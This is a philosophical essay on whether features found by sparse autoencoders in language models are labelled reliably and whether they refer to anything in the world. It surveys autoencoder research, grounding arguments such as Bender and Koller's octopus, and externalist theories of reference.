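The merged feature lowers the sparsity penalty as long as the "starts with S" feature stays inactive on "short". Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data built from four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one occurred only alongside another, the autoencoder merged the two directions, and the general feature no longer activated when the specific one was present.

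They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, across three language models, and it was more common in larger and sparser autoencoders. No autoencoder feature identified first letters as well as a linear probe did, which shows that the information was present in the model and the autoencoder had failed to isolate it. So the model did not misrepresent "short" when the feature failed to activate on it. But this also means researchers can't read a model's errors directly from a feature's activations. A feature labelled "deception" could fail to activate on one kind of lie because a more specific feature has absorbed that kind.

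The size of an autoencoder also affects which features it finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether autoencoders could find a unique and complete list of indivisible features. They tested completeness by inserting single features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. A feature that improves the reconstruction adds information the smaller autoencoder lacked, while one that worsens it duplicates information already there. In GPT-2, an autoencoder with 1,536 features had 657 with no close counterpart in an autoencoder with 768. One of these new features was for the phrase "make sure".

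Larger autoencoders add features that smaller ones miss, but they also combine features that smaller ones keep apart. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small autoencoder may learn six features and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one may learn nine, one for each combination, because then only one feature has to be active at a time. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of another autoencoder. It broke the feature for Albert Einstein into parts that they summarised as scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The breakdown is far from exact, since the parts accounted for only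 about 55 per cent of the variance in the directions.

Leask and colleagues studied only two models and no very large autoencoders. They advise choosing the autoencoder size that suits the task. Williams and colleagues defend this practical approach by comparing it to biology, where researchers study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without treating one level as the true one. In their view, a way of dividing up a network is good if it helps people explain, predict and change what the network does.

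This answer is reasonable for describing a model, but it leaves a difficulty for claims about reference. Anyone who says that GPT-2 has a state that refers to Einstein must say which state it is. One autoencoder gives a single direction, while another gives a mixture of general properties that could in principle fit somebody else. A claim about reference is safer if it holds at both levels of detail.

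### Controls with nothing to find

A test of labels should fail when there is nothing meaningful to label. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked this by choosing random directions in BERT's activation space. Both annotators found a pattern in the sentences with the highest activations for 82 per cent of the random directions and 80 per cent of the neurons, compared with 14 per cent of sets of random sentences. Finding a pattern was therefore not evidence that a neuron was special.

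Those random directions were still in a trained model, but Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and still found features that scored as interpretable. A likely reason is that an untrained network still produces similar activations each time it receives the same token. An autoencoder can then find a direction for "coffee", and the label "the word 'coffee'" will predict that direction's activations well. Similarly, Davies and Khakzar (2024) note in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that a sufficiently complex probe can learn a property from its own training examples, whatever model it is applied to.

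The result for random models undermines the scores more than it undermines the features of trained models. A network with random weights produces gibberish, so strengthening a feature in it can't make it write coherently about coffee. There is also no reason to expect such a network to connect the English and Chinese names of the Golden Gate Bridge, which share no tokens. Evidence from steering and translation is therefore stronger than a score based on ordinary English text. A high score is informative only if it clearly exceeds the score from an untrained copy of the same model.

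### A re-examination on an open model

Outside researchers can't repeat the work on Claude 3 Sonnet because Anthropic hasn't released the model. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* applied the same methods to Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model from Meta, using public autoencoders with about 32,000 features per layer. It reproduced the basic results. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and it was more active on test sentences closer to the topic. When the researchers strengthened the feature, the model's stated favourite drink changed from a margarita to coffee.

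Other labels were less accurate. The feature behind the paper's title, labelled "references to coffee", was active on both "coffee" and "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin", so both its activations and its effects fit the letters "coff". Another feature, labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", was also active on the exposure of a photograph. A third, labelled as concerning wine and coffee, was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active on "cup of poison". A feature labelled as concerning climate change was active on more than 96 per cent of all tokens.

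Similar labels were also hard to tell apart by what activated their features. One layer had five features with labels about coffee, including one for cafés and one for coffee's cultural significance. The researchers chose ten terms to fit each label and measured how strongly each of the five features activated on every term. The feature with the matching label was the most active for only two of the five sets of terms.

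The effect of steering depended on its strength. With a feature for tennis set to a low strength, the model's answer for its favourite sport was soccer, and it changed to tennis only at a higher strength. A feature for the effects of coffee on health produced the answer coffee at a strength of 5, hot tea at 6, and ungrammatical text at 8. Strengthening a feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" produced the American robin as the model's example of a bird.

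These are chosen examples, so they show that bad labels exist but not how common they are. The labels also came from a different labelling model and much smaller autoencoders than Anthropic's, and the researchers assume that features in one model are a guide to features in another. Even so, a reader of the public catalogue could not have told the good coffee label from the bad one without testing both. The paper recommends paying less attention to what features represent and more to how reliably people can predict the effects of changing them. That may be enough for controlling a model, but it leaves aside the question of what features refer to.

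### The strong feature hypothesis

A broader doubt concerns the view that a model is a collection of nameable features. Good evidence supports the weak form of this view, which is that models represent many properties as directions. The strong form, called the *strong feature hypothesis*, is that a model's whole computation consists of such directions and that each has a single meaning people can understand in isolation. If this were true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model, and researchers could check whether the model is safe by going through the list.

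Critics of the strong hypothesis doubt that the world comes divided into simple concepts for the features to match. "Dog" can be seen as a simple concept or as a combination of breeds, and there is no obvious way to decide whether a model should have one feature for dogs or one for each breed. Some of a model's internal variables may also have no meaning outside the computation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter doesn't stand for anything in the program's input or output. A labeller who looked for a common theme in the passages that activated such a variable would either find none or mistakenly think they had found one.

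A further objection is that a system can have knowledge that isn't stored anywhere in particular. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this tacit representation. A chess program may choose a move because it scored best in a search through thousands of later positions. The program stores the choice but may have no internal state that represents the reason. Supporters of the strong hypothesis would expect a larger autoencoder to find features for the London boroughs that Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders missed. Critics of the hypothesis think that some of this knowledge may never appear as features.

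A label can also delay an explanation. Saying that a model recognises Arabic using an Arabic feature doesn't explain how the feature works. It could respond only to the letters of the Arabic alphabet or also to the grammar, and these would be very different things to represent.

These objections weaken any argument that a model doesn't represent something because nobody has found a feature for it. A model might still treat honest and dishonest speakers differently even if nobody has found a feature for honesty in it. The objections don't count against a particular feature with good evidence behind it. Researchers can show that a model has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge without cataloguing its other features.

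### What steering leaves open

Steering is the usual answer to doubts about a label, and it does rule some labels out. Suppressing the "coff" feature removed "coffin" from a sentence about a funeral, which nobody would expect of a feature for the drink. But a result that fits one label may also fit others. If strengthening a feature makes a model write about coffee, that fits the labels "coffee", "hot drinks", "café culture" and "the word 'coffee' and the words that usually accompany it". Philosophers of science say that such evidence *underdetermines* the choice between the labels.

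More experiments can distinguish between some of these labels. Amplifying a feature for hot drinks should also make tea more likely, and amplifying one for café culture should increase mentions of tables and waiters. Steering results still need careful interpretation, because other parts of the network process the change before it reaches the output. If amplifying the pigeon feature produces "robin", the feature could represent birds in general, or it could represent pigeons and raise the probability of every common bird, when "robin" was already more likely than the others.

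Experiments that measure when a feature activates and how it affects the output cannot show whether it represents "coffee" or "the way people write about coffee". Every input and output of a text-only model is text, so both labels predict the same results in every test. Choosing between them depends on a theory of what makes a representation about one thing rather than another.

Defenders of labels point out that similar features recur in different models. Leask and colleagues also found some almost identical directions in autoencoders of different sizes. Recurrence makes it less likely that a feature is an accident of one training run. It is weaker evidence against a fault in the method, since Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they examined. Recurrence also doesn't show whether a feature refers to coffee or to writing about coffee, because different models learn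 from much the same text.

### What a label must pass

The failures above suggest what a label needs before anyone uses it in a claim about reference.

- The label is precise enough for two people to agree on which passages fit it, and the researchers fix it before the test.
- It predicts both activity and silence on new text from several sources, including passages chosen to separate it from its closest rivals.
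- Changing the feature at ordinary strengths changes the output as the label predicts, on cases that played no part in choosing the label.
- It does clearly better than simple alternatives, such as random directions, an untrained copy of the model, and a direct search for activations that correlate with the relevant words.
- It still fits when researchers use an autoencoder of a different size or a probe.

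The better of the coffee features in Llama 3.1 meets part of this standard. Its label held for new passages in three languages and for steering in both directions, but the tests used only a handful of sentences and no baseline. A label that met every condition would be a well-supported description of what activates a feature and what the feature does. A theory of reference would then have a definite state to explain, but we would still need the theory to determine whether that state is about coffee or only about text.

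## The case that text alone gives no reference

A label could pass all those tests and still describe a feature that is about nothing beyond text. Many researchers think all features in text-only models are like this, for one of two reasons. The *form-only view* is that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn what the words are about. The *relations-only view* is that features get meaning from their relations to one another, but this meaning doesn't include reference.

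*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) describes the form-only view as the most commonly accepted one. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers thought a model could gain a nontrivial grasp of language from text alone.

### The symbol grounding problem

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) discusses programs that manipulate symbols using rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. A chess program might move the token "N" around a table of numbers, and people can interpret the token as a knight, but nothing in the program depends on that interpretation. Harnad calls such a token's meaning "parasitic" on the meanings in people's heads, like the meaning of the words in a book.

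He builds on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following rules about the shapes of the characters. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle concludes that a computer following the same rules wouldn't understand them either.

Harnad's example, the Chinese-Chinese dictionary, has an easier and a harder version. In the easier one, an adult who already speaks another language might learn some Chinese from the dictionary, much as cryptologists decipher ancient scripts by using their knowledge of a language and the world and guessing what the writers were likely to discuss. In the harder one, someone learning Chinese as a first language would have nothing to start from. Harnad adds in a footnote that access to all of Chinese literature wouldn't help. A language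 model's situation is closer to having that literature than to having a dictionary.

His solution requires only some symbols to be connected to perception. A system that has learned to recognise horses and stripes by sight can define "zebra" as "horse" and "stripes" and then recognise a zebra the first time it sees one. The word "zebra" inherits its grounding from the other two. Most of a vocabulary could therefore get its grounding from text, but a text-only model has no grounded elementary words from which the rest could inherit it.

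Harnad exempted neural networks from the symbol grounding problem because they don't manipulate symbols by formal rules. This exemption applies less clearly to language models, because the networks he had in mind received sensory input and learned to name what was in it. A language model receives tokens, and the token for "horse" is no more like a horse than the word is. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models get around the problem without solving it, since people supply whatever grounding the text has.

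### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made the best-known version of the argument for language models. It followed a long discussion on Twitter in 2018, which the blog post *To Dissect an Octopus* recounts. They define *form* as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on paper, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. They define *meaning* as a relation between form and something outside language:

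*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

Here *E* is the set of expressions and *I* is the set of communicative intents, the things speakers want to achieve. *M* is the set of pairs that match an expression with an intent, such as "Could you open the window?" with the intent that the listener open a particular window. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. A collection of text contains many members of *E* but not the pairs in *M*.

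In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. It learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place.

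The octopus handles small talk well. When the remaining islander describes a catapult for coconuts that she has invented, the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. But it has noticed that these words occur in similar contexts to "mango" and "nail", so it replies with the praise that usually followed messages about those. She is satisfied because she reads a meaning into the reply. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of a few sticks, which are all she has. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail at this request.

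The argument has these steps:

1. The octopus receives only form.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
3. Form alone doesn't reveal what is at the other end of that relation.
4. So the octopus can't learn meaning, however well it predicts the messages.
5. A language model trained only on text is in the same position as the octopus.
6. So the language model can't learn meaning either.

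If the argument is sound, a "coconut" feature in Llama 2 tracks how people use the word "coconut" and nothing else. That use includes more than spelling, so the feature could also be active on the French "noix de coco" and on a description of a hairy brown fruit that falls from palm trees, because similar text surrounds all three. The translations that activated the Golden Gate Bridge feature are therefore compatible with the form-only view. They show that the feature groups different forms together, and Bender and Koller never denied that a model could do this.

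### Performance and meaning

The bear story involves a claim about performance as well as one about meaning. The performance claim has not held up well, because chatbots now routinely answer practical questions of this kind, including some chatbots trained only on text. One reason is that they have far more to learn from than the octopus did. The two islanders may never have mentioned weapons before, while a large collection of web pages includes survival manuals, accounts of bear attacks and instructions for making spears.

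A defender of Bender and Koller could reply that the models are repeating stored answers. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, take this possibility seriously and compare it to "Blockhead", an imaginary machine from a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block. Blockhead looks up good answers that its designers have prepared for every question a judge might ask. Most philosophers agree that it isn't intelligent, even though it behaves like an intelligent person. Millière and Buckner conclude that language models can repeat large parts of their training text but can also blend patterns from it into new outputs. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, adds that most models are too small to memorise more than a fraction of their training text, so they need some other way to predict it.

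None of this refutes the claim about meaning. Searle assumed from the start that the room's answers were perfect. Harnad wrote that the grounding problem concerns models of the mind, and that a program that did everything its designers wanted wouldn't need symbols with meanings of their own.

Tests of grounding that use only prompts run into the same difficulty. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) describes a benchmark in which models must work out a meaning for the invented word "kluben". A good answer shows that a model can build a coherent use for a new word, but it doesn't require the model to refer to klubens, since none exist.

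The claim about meaning depends mostly on steps 2 and 3. Søgaard argues that inferring a lack of semantics from a purely syntactic training objective requires the further premise that syntax is never enough for semantics, which he regards as an empirical claim that may be false. Bender and Koller think their conclusion holds a priori. Søgaard is right about the part of meaning that consists of inferences between sentences, since researchers can test whether a model has learned them. The premise is harder to test for reference, because people first have to agree on what reference requires. Some philosophers would also reject the comparison in step 5, because they think the user of a word can inherit its reference from earlier speakers.

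### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject step 2. They point out that "justice" and "wit" are meaningful but have no obvious referent. People can think about things that don't exist, such as an aphid-sized accordion, or that can't exist, such as a perpetual motion machine. People can also reason that the King of San Francisco, if there were one, would presumably live in one of the city's better districts. And a treaty remains in force after someone burns the paper it's written on, so the word "treaty" doesn't mean the paper.

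These examples show that a word can have meaning without referring to anything. It is less clear that a whole vocabulary could have meaning if none of its words referred. "Aphid-sized accordion" is made from words for things that exist, much as Harnad's "zebra" is made from "horse" and "stripes". "The King of San Francisco" likewise describes an imaginary person using the name of a real city. Someone could accept all of the examples and still think that meaning has to begin with some words that refer.

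Piantadosi and Hill propose a version of *conceptual-role semantics*. Block's *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (1997) defines this as the theory that a representation's meaning is its role in the thinker's life, for example in perception, thought and decision-making. That role includes the effects a thought would have in other circumstances as well as its actual effects.

Their main example is "postage stamp". Part of its role consists of a few inferences:

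- If a letter has a stamp, someone has paid for the stamp.
- If a letter has a valid stamp and an address, the post office should deliver it.
- If a letter has no stamp, the post office may refuse it.

None of these involves paper, glue or a picture of a monarch. Piantadosi and Hill imagine stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house, and chemical stamps used by intelligent ants. People recognise all of these as stamps because they fit the role, even though nobody considered them when learning the word. A change in one concept also carries over to related concepts. When credit cards became a form of payment, people knew immediately that they could buy stamps with them.

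On this account, a model that has learned these connections has acquired part of the meaning of "stamp". Piantadosi and Hill think a model can learn the connections from text because people's concepts shaped the text. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's motion. They also cite a result in physics showing that the shape of a system with several dimensions can sometimes be reconstructed from a single series of measurements. Another example is AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts protein structures. It often leaves the right space for a zinc ion, although its training data contained no zinc ions.

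The comparisons make it plausible that a model could recover relations not stated in its training data, but they don't show that it could identify what those relations hold between. An astronomer measuring the moon's movement already knows that the measurements are of the moon. Someone given the same numbers with no explanation might find the equation without learning that it described anything in the sky.

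Piantadosi and Hill are also less strict about reference than their paper's title suggests, treating it as an optional part of a word's role that is relevant to some concepts and not to others. In their view, the octopus has part of the meaning of "coconut" but lacks other parts, including what coconuts look like. They compare it to people before the discovery that water is H₂O, who already had a meaningful concept of water and later enriched it.

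### Two things with the same pattern

The standard objection is that relations alone can't distinguish two subjects with the same pattern. Physics offers an exact case. The first equation below describes a weight on a spring, and the second describes an electrical circuit:

*m x*″ + *b x*′ + *k x* = *F*

*L q*″ + *R q*′ + (1/*C*) *q* = *V*

In the first equation, *x* is the position of a weight with mass *m*, *b* measures friction, *k* is the stiffness of the spring, and *F* is the applied force. In the second, *q* is electric charge, *L* is inductance, *R* is resistance, *C* is capacitance, and *V* is voltage. The mark ′ means the rate of change of a quantity, and ″ means the rate of change of that rate. Apart from the letters, the equations are identical. A student who had learned only how the letters relate could solve problems with either equation without knowing which one describes a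 spring.

One answer is that ordinary text contains many more relations than these. People connect "force" with pushing, muscles and car crashes, and "voltage" with batteries and electric shocks. Swapping the two words everywhere would require swapping "muscle" and "battery" too, then the words connected to those, until some connection failed to match. Although many pairs of subjects share an equation, a pair that shared every connection in a language would be very rare.

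This answer doesn't deal with the problem of artificial relations, which the mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928. Suppose a model has three states, A, B and C, with one connection from A to B and another from B to C. Any three spoons match this pattern if we invent a relation that holds from the first spoon to the second and from the second to the third. We can do the same for a network of any size, given enough objects. If any relation is allowed, we learn little more from the pattern than how many objects there are.

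Søgaard replies that the relations in a language model can't be chosen freely. The model uses a fixed measure of distance between its vectors, and its relations must correspond to ones that people recognise, such as distance in space or one thing being a kind of another. This rules out the relation between the spoons. But the rule depends on the interpreter's judgment about which relations are natural, and it doesn't explain why those relations determine what a state is about. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that the patterns of words must also have been caused in the right way. That could distinguish coconuts from an artificial substitute, but reference would then depend on causes as well as patterns.

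Conceptual-role semantics originally had a simpler answer, which was to count relations to things in the world as part of a concept's role. Gilbert Harman does this in a passage included in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*. A person can feel the push of a spring and get a shock from a circuit, so the concepts of a spring and a circuit have different roles. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) similarly argues that even *inferentialism*, the view that meaning comes from the inferences people make with a word, needs some link to the world, such as pointing and saying "this is a cat". A text-only model has no direct version of these links, so on this view it has only part of a concept's role.

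Supporters of the relations-only view can also accept the objection. If meaning is just a pattern of relations, two states with the same pattern have the same meaning and can differ only in reference. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) notes that people can infer one sentence from another by substituting terms, even if the terms don't refer to anything that exists. This position is consistent, but it implies that a feature labelled "force" means no more than "whatever plays this role". The objection remains a problem for anyone who thinks the relations also supply reference.

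### How the positions compare

Søgaard sorts the debate by whether a model has inferential meaning, whether it has reference, and where its reference comes from. He finds five positions in the literature and adds his own.

| Position | Inferential meaning | Reference | Source of reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No | None |
| Inference only | Yes | No | None |
| Mirroring | Yes | Yes | Internal relations that match relations in the world |
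| Communicative chains | Yes | Yes | Links to the people who wrote the text |
| Chatbots only | Yes | In chatbots | Feedback from people |
| Søgaard's own | Yes | Yes | Internal relations for some concepts, links to people for others |

He places Bender and Koller in the "syntax only" row and Piantadosi and Hill in the "inference only" row, but suspects the two rows describe the same view. A model that makes correct inferences about new text can't have memorised them all, so it must have learned something about how the meanings of sentences are connected. Someone who calls this "just syntax" may only be using the word more broadly.

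His test for inferential meaning is whether the model has a *world model*, by which he means a network of concepts that covers much of everyday life and whose connections people can recognise. He admits that the test can be hard to apply, because a model that separates nouns from verbs may look very much like one that separates things from processes.

The two views differ over method, even if they agree about what models can do. Bender and Koller draw their conclusion from the training data. Piantadosi and Hill say that training data and architecture can't settle what a model means, so researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to each other. If they are right, interpretability research is the appropriate way to study the question, but labelling features one at a time isn't, because a feature's meaning would lie in its connections to other features. A label such as "stamp"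 would only be a convenient name for the feature's place among them.

### What each view predicts about features

On the form-only view, features should track patterns in how people write. A feature labelled "honesty" should be active where text resembles other text about honesty or text by people who sound honest. If researchers keep the wording the same and change only whether the speaker is honest, the feature should stay the same unless the surrounding text reveals the difference. The view would also lose support if features encoded facts about the world that the training text didn't state, since step 3 of the octopus argument makes this surprising. Evidence of maps inside language models is therefore relevant, although a supporter can reply that the distance between two cities affects how often people mention them together.

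The relations-only view makes stronger predictions about how features fit together. Changing one feature should change a group of inferences. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", Claude Sonnet 4.5 named rugby. If the directions carry conceptual roles, the same swap should also change the number of players and the shape of the ball the model gives in later answers. If only the name changed, that would suggest the feature represents a word rather than a concept.

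Concepts without referents should also be as well organised as other concepts. The features for "perpetual motion machine" should connect to energy, friction and fraud as reliably as those for "washing machine" connect to laundry. A feature for honesty should connect to lying, trust and confession, and a feature for fear to danger and escape. These connections would not show that the model refers to honesty or fear, but their absence would count against the claim that its features have conceptual roles.

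Neither view allows a feature to be wrong about the world. Suppose every text a model received called Sydney the capital of Australia, and the model learned to connect its feature for Sydney with its feature for Australia's capital. If these features refer to the real city and country, the model misrepresents Australia. If they have no reference, the model has learned how those texts describe Australia and has made no mistake.

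## The case that features inherit reference from human language

If every text a model received called Sydney the capital of Australia, those texts would still be about Sydney, because their writers adopted a name that others already used for the city. *Externalists* about reference hold that this kind of history helps determine what a word refers to, even if the speaker doesn't know the history. Some of them argue that a language model's words have such a history too. On their view, a model that repeated the claim about Sydney would be mistaken about a real city, even though it has no senses.

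### Reference without acquaintance

An older theory, associated with Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, holds that a name refers to whatever fits the description a speaker connects with it. Koch notes in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that the octopus argument relies on a similar condition, that anyone who uses the word "coconut" must be able to tell coconuts from other things.

Koch quotes the philosopher Saul Kripke's alternative. Parents name a baby and talk about it to their friends, and the name spreads "from link to link as if by a chain". A speaker far along the chain may have heard of the physicist Richard Feynman without knowing any of his theories, being able to tell him from the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, or remembering who first mentioned him. Kripke holds that the speaker still refers to Feynman, because the chain goes back to Feynman. Someone must first fix what a name refers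 to, usually in the presence of its bearer, and later speakers pass the reference on.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give a case in which the chain and the description point to different people. A student called Luke first learns of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano by reading that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete, which Kurt Gödel actually proved. When Luke texts the claim to a friend, his only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel, so on the description theory the text is about Gödel and true. Mandelkern and Linzen think it is clearly a false statement about Peano. If they are right, Luke can refer to Peano without having met him or knowing anything of substance about him.

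### Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about words for substances. Mandelkern and Linzen retell his thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet that matches Earth in every way people can observe without chemistry. Its rivers contain a liquid that Putnam calls XYZ, which has a different composition from H₂O. Nobody on either planet knows chemistry yet, and the people of Twin Earth speak a language that sounds exactly like English.

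On Earth, "water" refers to H₂O, so a visitor from Earth who called a Twin Earth lake "water" would be wrong, because the lake contains XYZ. People on Twin Earth use the same word to refer to XYZ. People on the two planets have the same beliefs about the liquid, so the difference in reference must come from the liquids themselves and each community's history with them.

Putnam also pointed out that people defer to experts. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something false if he points at an elm and calls it a beech, because his word refers to whatever tree experts mean by it. Similarly, most people who talk about uranium are referring to it even though they have never seen it and couldn't identify it.

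### Strings with a history

Bender and Koller argue from the premise that a model receives only form. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the forms it receives have a history of being used to refer. They imagine ants at a picnic whose tracks happen to spell out Luke's sentence about Peano. The tracks are not about Peano, because nothing connects them to him. Luke's text contains the same letters, but his "Peano" descends from other people's uses of the name, and so does the "Peano" in a model's training data. This history could determine what the model's word refers to even though the model has no access to it, since Luke doesn't know the history of his word either.

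The main question for Mandelkern and Linzen is therefore whether a model belongs to the community that uses the word, and they leave it open. Their example is Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and has learned to exchange messages through a screen. They expect most people to agree that Izzy refers to Peano when he writes "Peano". The example makes it plausible that isolation doesn't prevent reference. But Izzy is a person who can write "Get me out of here!" and mean it, which may be why readers count him as a member of the community.

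### Whether borrowing requires an intention

On Kripke's account, a speaker borrows a name's reference only if they intend to use the name as the earlier speaker did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has not borrowed its reference. A model without intentions would seem to fail this condition.

Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the intention must be undemanding, since children refer to things without being able to think about reference or speech communities. Koch argues that a model needs no intention at all. In his view, Kripke's condition exists to ensure continuity between earlier and later uses of a name. Training can ensure this continuity in place of a speaker's intentions, because developers build models to use words as the training texts do. After that, only a decision to use the name differently would break the chain, and a system without intentions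 can't make that decision. Koch extends the argument to words that people introduce by pointing to samples and then apply to everything of the same type. He thinks these words include "water", "tiger" and "money".

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that training uses text only as data about sequences of words. Someone who counts how often "and" occurs in philosophy books doesn't need to know what Kant meant, and isn't continuing a conversation with him. The essay still concludes that ChatGPT's names can refer, on the grounds that its designers intended it to give true answers and succeeded. The comparison with counting understates what training does, since nobody learns to use the name "Kant" appropriately by counting "and". But it exposes a weakness in Koch's argument. On Twin Earth, people use "water" in exactly the same pattern as on Earth but refer to something else. Continuity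 of use is therefore not enough for continuity of reference, which must depend partly on causal history.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) use ambiguous words to defend the claim that meaning requires intentions. In one example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a piece of sports equipment. Her statement is false, even if everyone around her assumes that she meant the equipment. The word's history can't explain this, because people have used "bat" for both things. They conclude that "bat" in a model's output has no definite meaning.

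Part of their case, that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector in both senses, is true only of the vector a token starts with. Later activations depend on the preceding tokens, as with "bank", so features can separate the two senses when the context does. When it doesn't, as in Sita's sentence, a person still means one of them, and it is unclear what in a model would correspond to that.

### New names for new things

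Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask whether a model could be like a photocopier, with no beliefs, desires or intentions of its own. A photocopy of "Shakespeare was born in 1564" refers to Shakespeare even if the page blew into the machine, because the name was copied from one that an author wrote.

New sentences need a further explanation. Lederman and Mahowald describe a simple program that replaces names in a sentence at random, producing "Plato was born in 1564". They regard the result as false but meaningful, because the program takes the name from human text and preserves the sentence's grammar. They suggest that language models similarly preserve the intelligibility of their training text, so even new sentences can get their meaning from old ones.

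This explanation fails when a model invents a name for something new. Suppose a model is asked for an original bread recipe and gives one for "Tarrowby loaf", adding that Tarrowby loaf keeps for three days. The name seems to refer to the new bread, but no earlier author used it that way, so the model can't have inherited its reference. Lederman and Mahowald point out that this problem wouldn't arise if models had beliefs, desires and intentions. According to *interpretationism*, a system has these whenever attributing them to it explains its behaviour well, even if it isn't conscious.

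Koch allows that a model could in principle introduce a name by giving a description that users then adopt. The reference of "Tarrowby loaf" could then depend on inherited words such as "rye" and "oven". But it is disputed whether a system without intentions can introduce a name. The model is also unlikely to have a feature for Tarrowby loaf, because its training ended before the name existed, so it would have to represent the loaf by combining features it already had.

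### Externalism for systems unlike people

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, think externalists have tied their theories too closely to human beings. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that gives a loan applicant, Lucie, a score of 550. Lucie asks what makes this number a measure of her creditworthiness. The network's structure can't be the whole answer, because different training could have made the same program rate political affiliation instead.

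Cappelen and Dever take an externalist theory and remove whatever is peculiar to people. The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information a speaker associates with it. If most of what someone has heard about "Peano" ultimately came from Peano, the name refers to him, however garbled the information. Cappelen and Dever's version leaves out the speaker's beliefs, so a system can refer to an object if that object is the dominant causal source of a set of information the system received in training.

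This proposal is easier to apply to features than Kripke's chain because it doesn't require anyone to pass on a name. Lucie asks what a neuron's output of 13,483 means, and the bank replies that the number means nothing by itself. An interpretability researcher who labels a feature "honesty" claims that at least some internal numbers do mean something.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that "Muhammad" is the name of millions of people, so it may have no dominant source. If a famous boxer were the dominant source, a model's use of the name would refer to him even in a message giving another Muhammad his credit score. Features that respond to context could help here, as with "bat". Their deeper objection is that most effects don't represent their causes, so having a dominant cause can't be enough to make a feature a representation.

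### From words to features

Most of these arguments concern words, which pass from one speaker to another. But training creates a model's features, and no earlier speaker has used them. A feature is therefore not another use of a word in the training data, so Kripke's causal chain doesn't extend directly to it.

People also go from learning a name to having thoughts about what it names. After learning to write "Peano", Luke can wonder whether Peano was Italian. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this by saying that a person acquires a concept along with the name, and that the concept then explains how she uses the name. A feature could inherit reference in a similar way if the model formed it largely through exposure to a name and it now contributes to the model's use of that name. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is a good candidate.

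The comparison with thoughts also weakens the demand for an intention. An intention to use "Peano" as other people do already has content, since it is about a name and other people. If content always required a further intention, that intention would require another, without end. Some internal states must therefore have content without anyone intending it, though this doesn't show that a model's features are among them. An account of inheritance still has to distinguish features that represent their causes from features that are only effects of those causes. One proposal is that training creates this difference by giving features a function.

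The simplest rule would be that a feature refers to whatever the words that activate it refer to. This creates the disjunction problem, because a feature active on both "coffee" and "coffin" would refer to both. The dominant-source rule handles this case better. If 95 per cent of the feature's total activation in training came from text about coffee and 5 per cent from text about coffins, coffee would be the dominant source, so the feature would refer to coffee and its activations on "coffin" would be errors. But a feature for the letters "coff" could have the same percentages, because people write about coffee more often than coffins, and the rule would wrongly make that feature refer to the drink. Researchers therefore have to use the usual tests of a label to rule out the letters before they can rely on the rule.

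A feature that responds to several languages can still refer to one thing. The English and Chinese names of the Golden Gate Bridge reached the training data through different chains, but both lead back to the same bridge. General words are more difficult because languages divide things differently. Russian has separate everyday words for dark blue and light blue, so a feature active on both of them and on English "blue" would have three chains leading to three ranges of colour. If most of the training text were English, the English range might be the dominant source, but it would be just as reasonable to say that the feature's reference is indeterminate. Mandelkern and Linzen accept a similar result for words, since a model may belong to many speech communities, and they think the same happens to people on a smaller scale.

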